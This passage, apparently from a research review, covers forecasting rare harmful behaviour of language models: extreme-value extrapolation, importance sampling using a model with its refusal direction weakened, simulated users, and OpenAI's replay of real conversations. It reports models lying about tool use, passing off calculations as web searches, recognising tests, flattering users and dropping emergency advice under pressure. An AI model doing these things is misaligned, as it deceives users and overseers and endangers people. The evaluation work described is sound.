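| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Each query in a test of 1,000 would be unlikely to produce the behaviour, but the worst query in a million is forecast to produce it about once in every 15 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, with location μ and scale β. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds a high value ψ is

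S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

The logarithm of this is a straight line with slope −1/β. Of the other two types, one describes heavier tails, in which extreme values are more common, and the other describes tails with an upper limit.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws for loss. Like training, picking the worst of n queries is a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar straight line on logarithmic axes. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line stays straight. The tail of a bell curve bends on this graph, even though the maximum of many draws from it approaches a Gumbel distribution.

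### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, designed to obtain information that a model should withhold. They tested two Claude models and the versions of them without post-training, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk over 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

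| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Underestimates of worst-query risk | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did worse because its curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error because it may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

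When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all settings. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate from a model's token probabilities, but it leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was low, at 0.17, but with so few replies the method could measure only fairly high probabilities. Forecasts of power-seeking and similar choices in multiple-choice questions also did better than the baseline.

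None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Using a thousand test queries to predict behaviour over a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When the most dangerous queries are missing

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using 85,601 real messages marked as toxic from a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. This error showed no clear trend as models got larger.

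These tests used only 44 messages to make each forecast, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm. But the forecasts for the real messages tended to be too low, even though the method has a bias in the other direction. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that fitting a line to ten points tends to give forecasts that are too high, even if the tail is perfectly straight. On average, a forecast for 100 times as many queries as in the test gives the level expected for about 460 times as many. This bias may be one reason why the original study had so few underestimates.

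One possible cause is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test. The researchers built an example in which models had to keep a password secret. Most attempts to extract it used ordinary tricks, but 0.32% used text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 attempts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary tricks, and drawing it in a better way would not help because the test contains no information about the dangerous kind of query.

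Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. They fine-tuned small models to reduce the gap between the forecast and the worst result in a larger set of queries. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic messages, the first attempts broke the models, and most of their replies became strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, so it is not yet known whether this would work on a leading commercial model.

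### Making a rare reply common

Importance sampling measures a rare failure by making it happen more often and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues compare the average internal activity of a model on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They weaken the activity in that direction to make an unsafe version of the model, sample k replies from it, and calculate

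estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(rᵢ) × P(rᵢ) / Q(rᵢ)

Here h(rᵢ) is 1 if reply rᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of that reply under the original model, and Q is its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time, with every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

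In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also made it practical to study how wording affects risk. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A measurement from a single wording therefore poorly predicts how the model will respond to a whole population of users.

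Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of these rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared, in different words, in the first. Requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

The correction works badly if the unsafe model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The unsafe model produces the first kind in half its replies but the second in only one in 100,000. Most samples of 500 replies will contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one sample in 200 will contain one, which counts as five failures and makes the estimate roughly 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a developer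 who makes only one estimate will almost always get a figure that is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to avoid this by training the unsafe model's weights and easing off when a few replies begin to dominate the estimate. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the failure to start with. It estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to check, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. However, the events were simple, such as particular tokens appearing, and the models had at most 2.6 billion weights.

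Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, copy the partial replies that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. Each copy is given less weight, so the final estimate of how often the model fails is still correct on average.

A method can also find no failures and return an estimate of zero, which a developer might take as proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that the choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error would be. In their tests on very small models, when they penalised underestimates more heavily, the best-scoring method changed to one that tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer that method, even though it would raise more false alarms.

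### Models seen only through their outputs

Importance sampling needs access to a model's weights or internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. RareTrap splits a rare event into a series of more common steps.

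They applied it to replies that run on far too long, which waste computing power. A program generates 1,000 random prompts, each about 40 tokens long, and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It makes small changes to these prompts, accepting only changes that keep the replies above the new minimum length, until it has another 1,000, and then repeats the process.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, a tenth of replies exceeded 878 tokens. A tenth of those exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of those exceeded 8,118. Of the replies in that last group, about a third reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these gives

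0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 calls to the model, in which direct sampling would have found only about one such reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling, but the researchers didn't check the method on much rarer events.

The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length is ideal for this, but it is harder to say which of two safe replies came closer to giving dangerous advice. The prompts were random strings of tokens that few people would type, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates for open models changed by a factor of up to 100. They say their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour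 occurs in real use. They also note that OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations, which use realistic messages, lose precision when events are rare enough.

### When use differs from the test

A developer who uses any of these measurements to predict the number of failures after release has to assume something about what people will ask. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the test attempts only from the mildest kind of attack and the later attempts from the other kinds.

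A test that closely resembles real use can still miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures but have very different extremes. Suppose that after release, two messages in every billion are of a new kind that always causes a failure. Comparing a million test messages with a million real ones would almost certainly show no difference, yet a billion real messages would include about two failures that the test gave no reason to expect.

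Releasing a model can also change what people ask, because they may start using it for new things if it is better than the last one. Hostile users adapt to the model more directly. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply seems fairly safe if each person sends it once, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. They can also reword the request after each refusal, and the experiment with rewrites suggests how much this could help. If they then publish a wording that works half the time and 1,000 others each try it once, a request that was absent from the test produces about 500 harmful replies.

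Angell and colleagues tested only single messages. They suggest that importance sampling could cover whole conversations if a simulated user wrote the user's messages, but the estimate would be only as realistic as the simulated user.

A developer can allow in advance for some differences between the test and real use. If it is confident that high-risk queries will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test, it can forecast for ten times as many queries as it expects. This doesn't help with kinds of query that are missing from the test.

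Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer can measure elicitation probabilities on real queries, watch how the highest ones grow, and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. The forecast then uses data from users instead of an assumption about them, and it doesn't have to extrapolate as far. Going from the first 10 million real queries to a billion is a factor of 100, which is within the range the researchers tested. The developer can also refit the line when a new kind of use appears, though a sudden change can still make past queries a poor guide to future ones.

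Scale also makes monitoring harder. If an automatic judge reads 2.5 billion messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 250,000 false alarms. A real failure that occurs once in a million messages would add only 2,500 real ones, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. If a failure does irreversible harm the first time it happens, a warning helps only if rising probabilities reveal the danger before the failure appears in a reply.

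## Predicting behaviour with simulated users and replayed conversations

To test a new model in conversation before release, developers need a substitute for the user. They can use a simulated user, which responds to whatever the model writes but may not respond as people would. They can also replay messages that real people wrote in old conversations, though these stay the same whatever the new model writes. In 2026, researchers compared both substitutes with real use.

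### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated users in ChatBench and the Oxford trial did better than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, looked for the reasons using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Language models normally play the customers. The researchers recruited 451 people to play them instead, and compared these people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. Both groups dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

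The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, and its highest success rate with one of them was 77.8%. A developer who relied on that model would expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, but with people it failed about 36% of the time.

The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than people did. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer:

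| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also volunteered more information than real ones. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulated one often gave the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. When a conversation went badly, real customers were more likely to complain, while simulated ones politely tried something else. The counts of these reactions are approximate because they relied on word lists and text patterns.

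To summarise the differences, they compared each simulator's figure for a behaviour, M, with the figure for people, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

As a simulated user, GPT-4o scored 7 out of 100 for short messages and 48 for politeness. An overall index averages the scores for four groups of such behaviours with two other measures, one comparing the agent's success rates and the other comparing users' ratings of the conversation. On this index, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

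A higher index doesn't guarantee a better forecast of how often the agent will succeed. GPT-4o scored 71.2 on the index, and its success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 percentage points across tasks of different difficulty, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher, at 73.5, but its success rates were off by 17.2 points. A simulator can sound unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rate, so a developer should check it against the quantity they want to forecast.

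Even an accurate success rate may not measure what matters to customers. The benchmark counts a task as successful if the customer database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. GPT-5.1's ratings were a poor substitute for people's, since it rated the agent as much more human-like than they did. The people in this study were also playing a role, so real customers may differ from both them and the models.

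### The variety of real users

A simulator can match the average user and still produce a wrong forecast. Suppose an agent needs two details to complete a task. Half of real users give both and the other half give neither, so the agent succeeds half the time. If simulated users have a 50% chance of giving each detail, independently, they also average one detail each, but the agent succeeds only 25% of the time.

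*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole range of behaviour of real and simulated users. The researchers took real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with older ChatGPT models, and gave each of 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A language model described how the user in each conversation made requests, supplied background and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups.

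On this measure, zero means an identical mix of behaviour. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gap was wider on writing, where the closest simulator, UserLM-8b, differed from real users by 0.411, compared with 0.020 between samples of real users. The 0.411 may understate the difference, because UserLM-8b's training data included WildChat conversations.

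Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. A Llama model with 8 billion weights was closer to real users than one with 70 billion. Combining two simulators that behaved differently produced a mix of behaviour closer to that of real users than either simulator produced alone.

### Prompting and training simulators to behave like people

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write such an instruction for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Its messages became more human in some ways, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The experiment was small, and a better instruction might still work.

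Work on conversational search, in which people look for information by talking to a system, found a similar limit. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) found that real users averaged 12.8 words per message, while a simulator with ordinary instructions averaged 37.5. Telling it to write about 12 words largely fixed the length. To test for subtler differences, they trained a classifier to tell real and simulated messages apart. Its score was the chance that it rated a random real message as more likely to be real than a random simulated one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored about 0.85 or more whatever instructions they gave the simulator. When they instead trained the weights of a small open model on real messages, the classifier scored 0.45.

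Three people also read whole dialogues and tried to pick out the simulated user. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 attempts with the ordinary simulator and in 4 to 11 with the trained one. Guessing would give about 15, so the low scores with the trained simulator suggest that some difference remained and made it seem more human than the real person. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead conclude that people couldn't tell the trained simulator from a real user.

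The training also made forecasts more accurate. The researchers ran each simulator's messages through a search engine on 116 difficult questions. Real users' messages found nothing relevant for 86% of these. In those cases, the ordinary simulator's messages found something relevant 57% of the time and the trained simulator's 14%. A developer who used the ordinary simulator could have released a search system that failed for most people. On an easier set of questions, neither simulator showed a detectable bias. However, the benchmark's organisers wrote the "real" messages, so they may differ from those of ordinary users.

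A simulator that is realistic for one purpose may not be for another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate users, was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, but it scored only 46.9 out of 100 on τ-bench. Training on real conversations improved ChatBench's simulator, but its developers tested it only on the kind of task it was trained on. This limits how much training can help with a new product, because there are no conversations with the product to train on yet.

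### Simulated patients for health chatbots

Simulated users can help find failures even if they are not typical users. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used them to test three health chatbots on WhatsApp: one on hearing problems in South Africa, one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one that screens people with breathing problems in India. Local experts who run the chatbots compared the simulated patients with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they judged the simulated patients representative.

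The simulated patients mixed Hindi with English, misspelled the names of medicines and revealed their symptoms over as many as ten messages. The researchers also told some of them to resist advice, because simulated users are too cooperative by default.

Testing over several messages exposed a failure that a single-message test would have missed. The chatbots recognised an emergency at first, but withdrew their advice when the patient played down the symptoms without adding any new medical facts. One chatbot agreed with a woman 32 weeks pregnant that reduced movement by the baby "can be normal" after she suggested that babies sleep a lot. Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning, although her child, who had an ear infection, had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. The problem appeared both in a model with medical training and in general-purpose models.

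Over two to four rounds of testing, the teams changed the chatbots' instructions and safeguards in response to what they found. However, the simulations can't show how often real patients play down an emergency or receive such a reply.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes similar tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to the model over a long conversation. OpenAI scores every reply, so it can catch a problem that appears midway. Because OpenAI makes these users deliberately difficult, the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

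### Replaying real conversations

To estimate ordinary rates, OpenAI replays real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
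4. Use a language model as a grader to count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

They applied this method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They first removed details that could identify people. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT use, but not all of it.

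The fifth step makes it possible to prove the forecast wrong. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 article for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposed testing how well people understand a new AI system by having them predict the results of evaluations before running them. Williams and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

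### Forecasting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI's older tests use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the rate of a problem in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%).

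Three of the older tests' six misses were in the extremism category. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the tests could not show a change in either direction. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on prompts that were difficult for an earlier model. But 13 cases are few, and the simulation's advantage shrinks when small changes are included. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the older tests in 16.

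### No overall gain over assuming no change

Another way to forecast a new model's rates is to assume that they will equal the old model's. This requires no simulation, so a simulation is useful only if it does better. For GPT-5.4, it didn't do so overall. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
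|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase the no-change forecast would have missed. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches, would nearly disappear. Instead, the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

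To compare the two kinds of forecast, the researchers scored each one by how improbable it made the observed result:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies, K is the number that showed the behaviour, and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66% of the time.

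The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation did worse than the other method on invented facts and better, by about as much, on lying about tools. It would have come out ahead overall if invented facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded instead. Twenty categories from one release are too few to settle which method is better.

The simulation did better where rates changed most. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

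The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates is also weak evidence that the simulation can foresee how a new model will differ. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. The correlation calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changed. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

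OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered. Williams and colleagues explain that they filed a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The simulation still outperformed the older tests, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers no longer count this advantage as a confirmed prediction. Their openness about these changes makes the results more credible.

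### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which they could do only after its release. Write r(A → B) for the rate of misbehaviour when model A replies to conversations from model B. Measuring each error as a ratio,

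total error = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / observed rate]

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. The second measures how far the simulation departs from the real service, because both sides of it use the same model and mix of conversations. If old conversations double the estimate and the simulation halves it, the two errors cancel out and the forecast is right by luck.

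The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. The researchers suspect this was mostly because they generated replies with different software from the real service, and they have since changed this. This is good news for the method, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

The researchers based their forecasts on conversations from a long period. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better, because rates can change a lot while a single model is in use.

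The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers infer that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking in hindsight.

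### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a forecast wrong if the model behaves well during the test and differently afterwards. Artificial tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test. It often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

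GPT-5.2 mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and many of those came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it could hardly tell them from real ones.

The researchers also checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for mentions of being tested, judged or monitored. In alignment tests, it stated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might judge or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. For replayed conversations, both figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

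A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does. Developers who replay real conversations have less reason to worry about this, which is one of the method's clearest advantages.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model does more than write text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't let an untested model repeat these actions on live systems, because it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The files may also have changed since the original conversation.

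Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. When GPT-5.4 compared real and imitated records of the same task, it at first mistook the imitated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the task, examples of past tool responses and permission to look things up without changing them. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the records apart.

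GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools, and the researchers had refined the imitator's instructions against the same judge, so a different judge might detect more. As a further check, they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to forecast that the model would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in coding work, almost always in minor ways. For example, GPT-5.5 was more likely to start changing things when the user had only asked a question. The rate of serious cases was 0.01% for both models.

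### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, which anyone can download. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Even though the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

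Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found clearer limits. About 95% of forecasts were off by a factor of no more than about 11. In six categories involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

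Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which of two explanations is right. Replies to ordinary chats may reflect a general level of safety that also affects how a model acts in high-stakes situations, or both methods may largely measure common faults, such as inventing facts. GPT-5.4 might rate other OpenAI models too generously, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same ranking.

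### What a single reply leaves out

Replaying conversations shows how a new model replies to people, but not how they would react. In the milk example, a replay would show that the retrained model asks about storage more often. It wouldn't show that more users then mention the kitchen counter, or that more get the right advice.

In a replayed conversation, the new model continues from the old model's replies, except at the start. If the old model endorsed a user's delusion, the replay tests whether the new model will keep endorsing it, but not whether the new model would have endorsed it in the first place. Since a model's earlier replies strongly affect its later ones, the new model could look worse or better in the replay than it will be on its own.

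Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, though they call the experiments preliminary and give no figures. If this holds generally, it may mean that the user reactions missing from replayed conversations matter little for forecasting rates of misbehaviour. But the same result could occur even if those reactions do matter, because a simulated user that is too patient and forthcoming could add as much error as the extra turns remove.

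The error analysis by Williams and colleagues is better evidence. When they replaced GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's, which include users' replies to GPT-5.4, no estimate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. For these behaviours and these two similar models, changes in what users wrote had a modest effect on the rates. They warn that this may not hold for a model with very different abilities.

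Users' reactions to the new model might matter more for emotional reliance, in which a model encourages a user to depend on it, because this dependence may build up as the person and the model respond to each other. The forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 32.1. Using old conversations accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, so some of this threefold error must come from other flaws in the simulation.

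The forecasts also depend on being able to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's grader counts a false statement as an invented fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If a future model invents facts just as often but its reasoning doesn't indicate this, the measured rate will fall. Comparing the forecast with the rate observed after release wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same grader would miss the same cases in real conversations and both rates would be too low.

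Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. In April 2026, it estimated that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its rules on harassment. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not fairly compare the April forecasts with what happened.

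In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. That is less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured or defined harassment.

The July card compares one simulation with another, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out. It forecasts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies on mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes were statistically significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories, and ten such tests would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

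OpenAI also reports a median error of 1.2-fold from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. This measures how well the simulation reproduces the behaviour of a model already in use. It doesn't include any error from changes in what people ask GPT-5.6 Sol, and it doesn't test the new forecasts.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an industry analysis, the model produced about half as many signs of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

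## Trials with real users, staged release and official requirements

Instead of relying on a stand-in, a developer can let some real people use a new model before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that was harmful but looked like an improvement in the trial.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's engineers often test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up.

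Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Changes that are harmless separately can easily cause trouble together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training scores each reply on quality and on user approval. An honest reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then:

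honest reply's score = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply's score = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering reply scores higher once w is above one third. If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.15, the honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of them. With all three, w is 0.45 and training starts to strengthen flattery. An engineer who tried the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. The real update was more complicated, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

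OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

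OpenAI's update had good test results, but a few people had unfavourable impressions of it. The company released it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

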